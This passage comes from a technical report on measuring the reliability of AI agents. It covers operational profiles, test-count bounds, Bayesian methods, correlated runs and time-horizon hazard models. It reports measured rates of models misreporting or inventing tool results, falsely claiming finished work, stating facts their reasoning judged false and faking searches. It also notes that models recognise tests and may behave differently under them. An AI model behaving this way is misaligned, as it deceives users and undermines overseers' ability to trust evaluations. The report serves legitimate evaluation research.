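θ_d = Σ K_u(x | d) · f(x)

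*Local probabilistic robustness* is the corresponding chance of success, 1 − θ_d. It differs from consistency because an agent that gives the same wrong answer to every wording is consistent but has a robustness of zero.

Suppose that 90% of the refund shop's customers with damaged items write a short message, on which the agent fails 0.1% of the time. The other 10% paste in a long exchange with the courier, on which it fails 1.1% of the time. The true failure probability for the class is then 0.2%. Testing only short messages would give an estimate of 0.1%, and testing both forms equally would give 0.6%.

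The variation can also come from the documents that an agent retrieves, the order of its context or the layout of an attachment. In each case, Zhao asks the assessor to show that the changed input is still the same task and that users produce such inputs. Paraphrases generated by another model don't show either of these things. Past messages and users' own edits are better evidence. If the frequencies remain uncertain, the assessor can take the worst result over a set of plausible distributions. If the shop draws its tests at random from real messages and does not change the wording, the sample already includes this variation, and the assessor should not count it again.

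An agent's profile has to describe the conditions the agent works in as well as the messages it receives. Zhao would include the state of the environment, the tools available, the agent's permissions and any human intervention. For example, a simple refund request becomes a different test when the payment service is down.

### Profiles from real use

Published studies of how people use language models are only a starting point. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe a 2025 OpenAI report by Chatterji and colleagues as the most comprehensive data on how groups of users use ChatGPT. They also mention Clio, a system that collects statistics on what people do with AI while protecting their privacy. Such studies can help estimate the balance between broad categories such as writing and coding, but they cannot show how many of the shop's customers will pay by gift card. A company's own records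 are closer to what it needs, although Zhao warns that they may contain few examples of important groups.

A company with existing users can also draw its tests from past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took random points in past ChatGPT conversations, kept everything up to the user's latest message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers graded real conversations in the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those from the test.

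The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model, in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
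| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claiming to have finished work that it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting facts that its own reasoning treated as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecasts predicted the threefold rise in misreported tool results, but they were wrong by a factor of 21 for the calculator behaviour. Across all 20 categories, they were no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. But they were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The researchers revised the forecasts after the release but before they looked at the results.

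The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real service, such as how the tools worked, rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Testing with an accurate set of requests is therefore not enough if the agent's tools behave differently in testing.

Replay also avoids the problem that models can often recognise artificial tests and may then behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it classed at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

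These rates measure how often particular kinds of misbehaviour occur in single replies, so they do not give a failure probability per task. A refund task may take many replies and can fail without any of these kinds of misbehaviour. The sample also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from companies that build on OpenAI's models through its API. The refund shop would probably be in that last group, so it would need to replay its own conversations.

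Outsiders can use public conversations instead, but their forecasts are less accurate. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which were collected in 2023 and 2024 from users who agreed to publication in return for free access. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI suggests on its alignment blog that people may not volunteer their more sensitive conversations, and that use has changed since the WildChat data was collected.

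Replaying an agent's work is harder because its actions have effects. The refund shop can't let an untested agent make real payments, and yesterday's order records may have changed by today. Williams and colleagues faced the same problem with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They had another language model imitate the tools, and gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. Without these resources, a model trying to tell the real session from the simulated one chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. With them, it chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. The simulated sessions therefore looked realistic, which is necessary for a good forecast but does not guarantee one.

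### Where the profile breaks down

Some future tasks will be unlike anything in the log. A standard estimate of their share, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the fraction of logged tasks that are the only one of their kind. If 12 of the shop's 1,000 requests were unique in this way, about 1.2% of future requests would be of kinds not in the log. That is six times the 0.2% limit from the imprecise Dirichlet model and more than twice p. The estimate depends on what the shop counts as a kind of request, so it is mainly useful as a warning that the list of classes is incomplete.

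Rare disasters cause a similar difficulty. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a replay of 1 million. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to produce such failures, then using weights to correct for the oversampling. Oversampling can't help when a new tool makes a new kind of failure possible, because none of the old conversations involve the tool.

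Users also change what they ask for as an agent gets better. Suppose the shop cuts the failure probability for gift-card orders from 11% to 6%, and then starts sending the agent cases that staff used to handle, so that these orders rise from 2% to 6% of its tasks. If the failure probability for other tasks stays the same, p rises from 0.50% to 0.63%, even though the agent has improved. Under the old profile, p would have fallen to 0.40%.

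Use can drift without any such decision. In the OpenAI study, the rate of misbehaviour for the typical category varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next. Changes to the system's instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues concluded that the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts than the longer period they used. The shop would therefore need to recount its classes and recalculate p regularly, and run new tests for any class whose contents seem to have changed.

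An agent also influences its own inputs. If it asks a confusing question, the customer's next message will be confused, and a log of conversations with an older agent will not contain that message. The shop can avoid part of this problem by defining each task by its starting point (the opening request and the state of the customer's account) and having a simulated customer respond to the agent. But the agent can affect the starting points too. If it often promises refunds and fails to pay them, more customers will open a conversation by asking where their money is.

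Deliberate attackers are the hardest case because they choose inputs that make the agent fail. A message that tricks the agent into paying a false claim might not appear for a year. If somebody then posts it on a forum, it could make up 5% of requests by the evening, then fall back to zero once the shop blocks it and the attackers look for another. Past requests can't give a stable p_k for such a message. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate claim that needs adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning. The shop can keep routine dishonesty in its profile, such as customers who falsely report a missing parcel at a fairly steady rate, but it should state that its p excludes people searching for the agent's weaknesses.

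## How many test runs a reliability figure needs

Suppose the refund shop draws its test tasks from real requests, judges every outcome correctly and finds no failures. Even then, p may be above zero. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of getting through a thousand tests without a failure. A run with no failures rules out only the higher values of p, and a longer run rules out lower values too.

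### What a clean record supports

If the tasks are independent, the chance that an agent completes n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, assessors rule out any p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 100 clean tasks the limit is about 3%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3%. The table shows how many clean tasks are needed to reach a given limit, and how long one person would need to check the results at two minutes per task.

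| Claim about p | Clean tasks needed | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| Below 0.5% | 598 | 20 hours |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |
| Below 0.001% | 299,572 | 10,000 hours |

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper*, a summary of their research for general readers, that an agent working alone in a high-stakes job needs a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999% before its remaining unreliability stops mattering. Checking the lower figure takes about 100 hours, while checking the higher one would take a full-time reviewer more than five years.

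These numbers hold only if test outcomes can be treated as independent trials with the same p. According to Zhao, this requires independent draws from the operational profile, a fixed configuration, a system reset between tasks and an accurate oracle. If the oracle misses one failure in ten, a clean record is easier to get, so the shop needs 3,328 apparently clean tasks instead of 2,995 to support a claimed failure rate of 0.1%.

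An agent's true failure rate must also be well below the claimed limit for it to have a good chance of passing. With a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the claimed limit, it would complete 2,995 tasks without a failure only 22% of the time. With a true rate of 0.01%, it would do so 74% of the time.

The shop can instead plan a test that allows a few failures. Supporting the 0.1% claim takes about 4,740 tasks if the test allows one failure and about 6,300 if it allows two. But the shop has to choose the plan before it starts. Suppose it intends to run 2,995 tasks, sees one failure, and then decides to continue to 4,740. An agent whose failure rate is exactly 0.1% can now pass with either no failures in 2,995 tasks or one in 4,740, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. If the shop changes the prompt after the failure, it has to start the count again.

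### Why testing cannot reach the highest targets

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this kind of arithmetic to aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). For continuous operation, the n in 3/n becomes the number of failure-free hours. Supporting a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours therefore takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine and 340 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli also argued that neither reliability growth models nor redundant versions of a program avoid the problem. Testers cannot check by experiment whether redundant versions fail independently at such low rates.

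Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a clean record says about the future. Suppose that before testing, the assessor considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally plausible. After n clean tasks, the probability that the next N will also be clean is:

(n + 1) / (n + N + 1)

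After 3,000 clean tasks, the chance of another 300 is 91%, but the chance of another 3,000 is only about 50%. Likewise, if a system runs for a year without failing, an assessor who started with no strong opinion should give it about an even chance of running for another year without failing. An assessor can be confident of a billion failure-free hours after a much shorter test only if they were nearly that confident before it. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice, and concluded that combining it with testing raises the level of reliability an assessor can justify, but not by enough to support a claim of a billion hours.

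Agents are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. OpenAI's replay study, described earlier, used about 1.3 million conversations, so the computing time for 300,000 tasks need not be an obstacle. Realistic tasks and accurate verdicts are harder to get. A shop with 1,000 refund requests a month would take 25 years to collect 300,000 of them, and both the agent and the customers would change in that time.

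### Counting evidence from before the tests

An assessor can reduce the number of tests needed by taking prior knowledge into account. An ordinary Bayesian analysis does this with a complete prior distribution for p, which is more than an assessor can usually justify. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Peter Bishop and colleagues set out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs. It then uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic answer while remaining consistent with those beliefs.

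In a simple version, the assessor states only a confidence θ that p is no higher than some very small value ε. The aim is to show that p is below a less demanding limit, b. The most pessimistic prior puts all of the favourable belief at exactly ε. It puts the rest just above b, where the agent is bad enough to break the claim but as hard as possible to catch. After n clean tasks, the confidence that p is no higher than b is then at least:

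θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Suppose the shop wants to be 95% confident that p is below 0.1%, and before testing it has some confidence that p is below 0.01%:

| Prior confidence that p is below 0.01% | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

A prior confidence of 90% cuts the number of tests needed by almost three quarters. With a prior confidence of 50%, the shop needs more than the 2,995 tests that the simple bound requires, because the method assumes the worst case for everything the assessor did not state.

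But someone has to justify the 90% confidence, which concerns a figure ten times stricter than the claim. The developers of a nuclear protection system can point to a short program that inspectors have read line by line and to similar systems that have run for decades. Some versions of the method also let the assessor state a probability that the program has no relevant faults, which supports claims about very long periods of use. Such a probability is hard to defend for an agent that chooses its words partly at random and accepts any message a customer writes. Nobody can inspect a language model the way an engineer inspects a short program, and a good record from last year's model is only indirect evidence about this year's. The shop's best source of prior confidence is probably the record of a very similar agent doing the same job, but the shop would have to argue that the differences do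 not matter.

### Why ten runs of one task are not ten trials

Realistic test tasks take work to write, so testers often run each one several times. If the agent clears its memory between runs, the runs of a given task may well be independent of one another, but they all share that task's difficulty. Once the agent has failed a task nine times, testers learn very little from a tenth failure about how often it will fail on other tasks.

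Let f(x) again be the chance that the agent fails on task x. The correlation between two runs of the same randomly chosen task is:

ρ = Var(f) / [p(1 − p)]

It is 0 if every task is equally hard and 1 if each task always has the same outcome. With n runs in total and m runs per task, the failure rate is as precise as it would be from this number of independent trials:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

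Suppose the shop runs 200 tasks ten times each and ρ is 0.6. The 2,000 runs provide as much information as 2,000 / 6.4, or about 312, independent trials. Zhao warns generally that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. More runs per task would add little, since five runs per task are already equivalent to 294 independent trials and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 200 / 0.6, or 333.

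A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for at least one agent. Bjarnason and colleagues reported that it succeeded 34.4% of the time on one attempt and 15.5% of the time on five out of five. If the tasks' success rates follow a Beta distribution, these results imply a correlation of about 0.56.

When no runs fail, the shop can't estimate ρ, and the agent may fail every run of some tasks and no runs of the others. The safest rule is therefore to count each task once, however often the shop repeats it. If 300 tasks run ten times each produce no failures, the shop can safely claim only that p is below 1%, although 3,000 independent runs would support a limit of 0.1%.

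Repetition can still be worthwhile when new tasks are expensive. If preparing a task costs C, and running and checking it once costs c, the number of runs per task that gives the most precision for the money is:

m = √[(C / c) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

This is a standard result from survey sampling. If a task with a reliable answer key costs $10 to prepare, each run costs 40 cents and ρ is 0.6, the best choice is about four runs per task. If the shop can take another request from its log, C is close to zero and the shop should run each task once.

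The same formula applies to different but related tasks, such as complaints about one faulty batch of kettles. The shop should either keep one request from each group or put the correlation within groups into the formula.

### Succeeding every time

A related measure is *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. Yao and colleagues used it in the original tau-bench paper in 2024. It is easy to confuse with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds. If a task has c successes in m runs, the usual estimate of its pass^k is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

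C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. For a task with eight successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power gives 33%, but this method overestimates pass^5 on average.

pass^k is not the chance of completing k different tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half, so that its overall success rate is 90%. On one task repeated five times, the chance of five successes is 100% for the first half and 33% for the second, an average of 66%. If five customers bring five different tasks, each new task is a fresh draw, and the chance of five successes is 0.9^5, or 59%. Whenever tasks differ in difficulty, pass^k is higher than the reliability over k new tasks. The refund shop therefore needs the 59%. The 66% would suit a company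 whose agent prepares the same report every week.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable*, a 2026 paper that fits a statistical model to records of agents' runs, states that such calculations assume the repeated runs are independent and identically distributed. This assumption fails if the agent remembers its previous attempt or if the supplier updates the model partway through the tests.

Rabanser and colleagues studied how agents behave on repeated tasks by testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 tasks in GAIA, which involve browsing the web, handling files and combining information in several steps, and the 26 tau-bench airline tasks without known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

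The researchers measured *outcome consistency* by averaging (2s − 1)² over the tasks, where s is the success rate for each task. With five runs, a task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome, 0.36 if one run differs and 0.04 if the split is three to two. This method slightly overestimates consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average with five runs, although its true consistency is zero.

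The newest models were not reliably more consistent than older ones across both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. The agents tended to take similar kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. In the summary of an earlier draft, which covered 14 models, Rabanser and colleagues reported consistency of 30% to 75%. They acknowledge in the final paper that they calculated this measure incorrectly in an earlier draft, so it is better not to rely on that range.

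The experiment compares agents. It does not try to establish a failure probability and is much too small to do so. An agent with a perfect record on 26 tasks could still have a failure probability as high as 10.9%, and on 165 tasks the limit is 1.8%. For an agent that fails 30% of the time and has a true consistency of 0.5, ρ is about 0.4, so the 130 runs on tau-bench provide about as much information as 50 independent trials, and the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, have newer successors, so the scores do not describe the best agents now available.

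A newer test covers more recent models but not agents. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across the variants and on repeated tries, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

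Much of that fall comes from multiplying probabilities. If errors were independent, a model that is right 96% of the time would get four answers in a row right 85% of the time, and one that is right 98% of the time would do so 92% of the time. The lower figures therefore reflect how a small error rate adds up for someone who needs every answer to be right, rather than a further weakness that the single-try scores missed.

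The scores also don't estimate failure rates in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly in four tries. This makes the exam closer to debug testing than to acceptance testing. Its margins of error do account for related questions. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the researchers calculated them by repeatedly resampling whole families of questions. Resampling single questions would have treated four variants of one puzzle as four separate pieces of evidence.

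### When one task affects the next

So far each task has started afresh, as HIP-LLM requires. If an agent keeps its conversation history, one mistake may lead to others, so failures may cluster. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) extends HIP-LLM with a *hidden Markov model* to account for this dependence.

The model assumes that a conversation is in one of K states, each with its own success rates. After each task, the conversation stays in its state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities. The states are hidden, so the method infers them from the order of successes and failures. When K is 1, tasks are independent and the method reduces to HIP-LLM.

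The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, both since superseded, on the two reading and two coding datasets used in the HIP-LLM study. They ran all the reading questions in one conversation and all the coding problems in another, so each model could see the earlier questions in that conversation and its own answers. To choose K, they fitted their statistical model to the first 70% of each conversation and checked how much probability it assigned to the outcomes in the remaining 30%.

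They chose three states for Claude's reading conversation and GPT-5.2's coding conversation, and one state for the other two. Three states made the actual outcomes only 24% more probable than the independent model did for Claude, and 31% more probable for GPT-5.2, differences that could easily be due to chance.

In Claude's reading conversation, the three states had success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. The states also tended to persist, and the estimated probabilities imply that the worst one lasted about 16 questions on average. This might mean the conversation had gone wrong in some lasting way. But the reading tests can contain several questions about one passage, so a few difficult passages might produce the same pattern.

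Allowing for dependence made the estimates from the real data less certain where the researchers had chosen three states. It made almost no difference to Claude's coding results, where they had chosen one state. The researchers also simulated one dependent and one independent data set, both with known success rates, and fitted both models to each. The errors and widths below are in percentage points.

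| Simulated outcomes | Model | Error in the estimate | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | Hidden Markov, three states | 0.06 | 16.2 |
| Dependent | HIP-LLM | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| Independent | Hidden Markov, three states | 2.17 | 14.6 |
| Independent | HIP-LLM | 0.80 | 2.6 |

With dependent data, the two central estimates were less than one point apart, but the hidden Markov interval was almost seven times as wide as the other. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that models which assume independence may be overconfident. The bottom half of the table weakens that conclusion, because the hidden Markov interval was also more than five times as wide when the outcomes were independent. Most of the extra width therefore seems to come from having more quantities to estimate. A check on Claude's reading results also suggests this. Shuffling the outcomes into a random order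 should remove any effect of one task on the next, so it should have narrowed the interval if dependence had caused its width, but the interval widened from 21.8 points to 22.8.

So the study provides a way to model dependence but little evidence about how much dependence real agents have. The researchers say that conversations made from benchmark questions are not direct evidence about real use. They also mention the simpler approach of scoring the whole session as a success or failure. This hides how performance changes within a session, but the assessor no longer has to model those changes. It would suit the refund shop, where a session is one customer's request. If the agent instead worked through a hundred requests in one session, the shop would get only one trial per session and would need many sessions.

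An assessor can also include the doubt about independence in the claim itself. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues cite work by Salako and Zhao, whose 2023 version of conservative Bayesian inference gives bounds that remain valid when test outcomes depend on one another. As with other conservative methods, weaker assumptions require the assessor to make a weaker claim or run a longer test.

### Failures too rare to appear in the tests

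Every bound so far treats each test as a pass or a fail. With a language model, a tester can sometimes also calculate how close the model came to failing. Erik Jones and colleagues use this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to predict behaviour that never appeared in testing.

One method estimates f(x), the chance that the model produces a particular bad output, for each test query. That chance may be one in a million. The method then forecasts how the highest f(x) grows with the number of queries, using *extreme value theory*, which engineers use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. It converts each f(x) to a score, −log(−log f(x)). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed a given score falls roughly along a straight line as the score rises. Extending that line gives a forecast of the highest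 f(x) among a larger number of queries.

For example, suppose that the riskiest query in a typical hundred has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the bad output, and the riskiest in a thousand has a chance of one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, which is two thirds of its previous size. A straight line in the converted scores means that it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase:

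| Number of queries | Highest chance of the bad output on any one query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly show no failures, but the forecast is that at least one of 100,000 users will probably send a query with a 1.7% chance of causing a failure. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

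The method is harder to use for an agent. When the bad output is a particular piece of text, the tester can calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities without waiting for it to appear. But a refund agent can make a wrong payment in many ways, depending partly on what the customer says and what the tools return. The shop would have to estimate f(x) by repeating each task, and a hundred runs are too few to tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million.

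The forecast also depends on risk rising smoothly from ordinary queries to the worst ones. Suppose the agent's payment tool has a fault like the one in the billing program, and mishandles every refund for more than 999 items. Then f(x) is 1 for those requests and close to zero for all others, with no intermediate values to indicate a trend. If the tests include no such request, the forecast will not account for the fault.

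In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to find by ordinary sampling. They used small language models and precisely specified input distributions. One method extrapolated from the models' internal calculations. The other searched for inputs that produced the rare output and weighted them by importance sampling. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. To use importance sampling on a real agent, the shop would need to know how likely a customer is to send each input the search finds. It can estimate that from its log for a gift-card refund request, but not for a strange message that no customer has sent yet.

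## How failure accumulates over a long task

So far this report has treated each task as a single event, but an agent may take hundreds of steps to complete one. If one wrong step can ruin the task, longer tasks should fail more often. A good model of how failures build up would let an assessor predict the failure rate on long tasks from tests on short ones, which are cheaper to run.

### A constant chance of failure at each step

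The *hazard* is the chance that an agent fails at the next step, given that it has not failed yet. The simplest model assumes the same hazard, h, at every step, so the earlier formula for a series of tasks also gives the chance of completing L steps:

R(L) = (1 − h)^L

With a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step, an agent completes a 100-step task 36.6% of the time. If the agent repairs a share c of its errors before they become fatal, the chance of a fatal error at each step falls from h to h(1 − c). Repairing half of them raises the chance of completing the task to 60.6%.

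This model is *memoryless*, meaning it gives an agent on step 90 the same chance of failing at the next step as an agent on step 1, whatever happened in between.

### Time horizons and half-lives

The best-known data on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled people on a suite of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then has an agent attempt each task about six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent usually finishes them several times faster.

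Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard per minute of human time could explain these results. The 50% horizon, T, is then a half-life like that of a radioactive substance, and the chance of success on a task of length t is:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success, so 80% becomes 64%. This model also predicts that the 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and that the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

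Ord plotted this curve over METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal test, that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable parameters instead of one. For the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures from March 2026 as about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. Ord's curve predicts 0.32, which lies between the two, but the ratio is a weak test. METR (2026) points out that both horizons are estimated from the same two-parameter curve, so better results on hard tasks can lower the estimated 80% horizon.

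People did not fit the model. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which comes from halving the success rate each time the length doubles, instead of once per half-life.)

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a *Weibull* curve, which allows the hazard to change:

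S(t) = exp[−(t/λ)^k]

λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

The choice of curve matters most for very short and very long tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR put GPT-5's horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. All three curves in the table pass through the 50% point, and the Weibull curve and the *log-logistic* curve, which METR uses, also pass through the 80% point.

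| Curve | Success at 25 minutes | Success at 8 hours | Longest task with 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 88% | 9% | 2 minutes |
| Log-logistic | 80% | 26% | 29 seconds |
| Weibull | 80% | 20% | 14 seconds |

Ord reports that the log-logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull, but he slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible model. He calls the 99% horizons deeply uncertain. METR does not publish 99% horizons. It says that measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

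Horizons have since grown much longer and harder to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used then. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete work that takes a person about a week. It also reports that the length of work models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

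The human times add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

Knowing that an agent has a 40-hour horizon is still little help in estimating the refund shop's p. Suppose a refund request takes a person five minutes. If the agent's curve has the same shape as GPT-5's, its failure rate on such a task is 0.14% with a constant hazard, 0.65% with the log-logistic curve and 1.1% with the Weibull. The highest figure is eight times the lowest, and the difference between METR's tasks and refund requests adds further uncertainty.

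### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

Ord's second conclusion, that the hazard falls during a task, does not follow from a curve fitted to many different tasks. Suppose half the tasks in a suite are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1% per step, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 5% per step.

| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
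| 10 steps | 99.0% | 59.9% | 79.4% |
| 100 steps | 90.5% | 0.6% | 45.5% |
| 200 steps | 81.9% | 0.004% | 40.9% |

The overall success rate falls by 34 points between 10 and 100 steps, but by less than five points over the next hundred. From the last column alone, the hazard appears to drop from about 2.6% per step at the start to 0.13% after 100 steps. This apparent drop comes from a change in the mix of successes, since almost all the long tasks that succeed are easy ones. A buyer with a hard 200-step task would read a 41% chance of success from the curve, when the actual chance is almost zero.

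Ord had described this effect in a footnote to the 2025 paper. METR's results show that its tasks differ in this way. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Ruiqi Zhao (2026), who is not the Zhao cited in earlier sections, proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that some pooled curves can't show whether the hazard within each task is constant or rising. A log-logistic curve could come from either kind of task if its 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon, as is the case for GPT-5.

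Repeated runs can help separate these cases. If the hazard is constant, attempting a one-hour task four times is as risky as attempting a four-hour task once. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four runs should therefore be a quarter of its ordinary horizon. Ruiqi Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which this length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. By this reasoning, a task about 2.3 times as long carries four times the risk, so the hazard rises.

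Ruiqi Zhao applied a similar test, based on pairs of runs, to METR's two public data sets. The main analyses gave no evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older data set, all five leading models showed a rising hazard, even when the analysis compared only runs from different batches to guard against faults in the test equipment that can affect a whole batch. The newer data set gave weaker evidence of a rising hazard. Three of the five leading models that allowed the same comparison showed one, but none of the ten did when the analysis used only tasks that people had completed while being timed.

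The test assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length and that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer. If two-hour tasks are also more intricate than one-hour tasks, failures will rise faster than task length even if the agent's hazard stays constant during each task. Ruiqi Zhao therefore recommends cutting the same task off at several lengths and running each version repeatedly. Until somebody does this, nobody can tell from METR's data whether an agent's hazard rises or falls during a task.

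### Modelling the steps of a run

An assessor can also model the path that a run takes. R. C. Cheung did this for conventional programs in *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model* (1980). Cheung divided a program into modules and gave each one a probability of working correctly when called. A second set of probabilities, which depended on what the user was doing, gave the chance of each module running next. Together these form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. The chain ends in either correct completion or failure.

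An agent has no fixed modules, so the assessor has to define the states from records of its runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, by Phat Tran-Truong and Xuan-Bach Le, presents a method for this called TraceToChain. The method describes each step by features such as the type of tool and any error code, then clusters similar steps into states. It counts how often runs move from each state to every other state, to success or to failure. It then adds one to each count before converting the counts into probabilities, so that a move absent from the records does not get a probability of zero.

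The chance of success within d steps is then:

R(d) = e(I − Q^d)(I − Q)^(−1) r

- Q is a table of the probabilities of moving from one unfinished state to another.
- r lists the probability of moving from each state directly to success.
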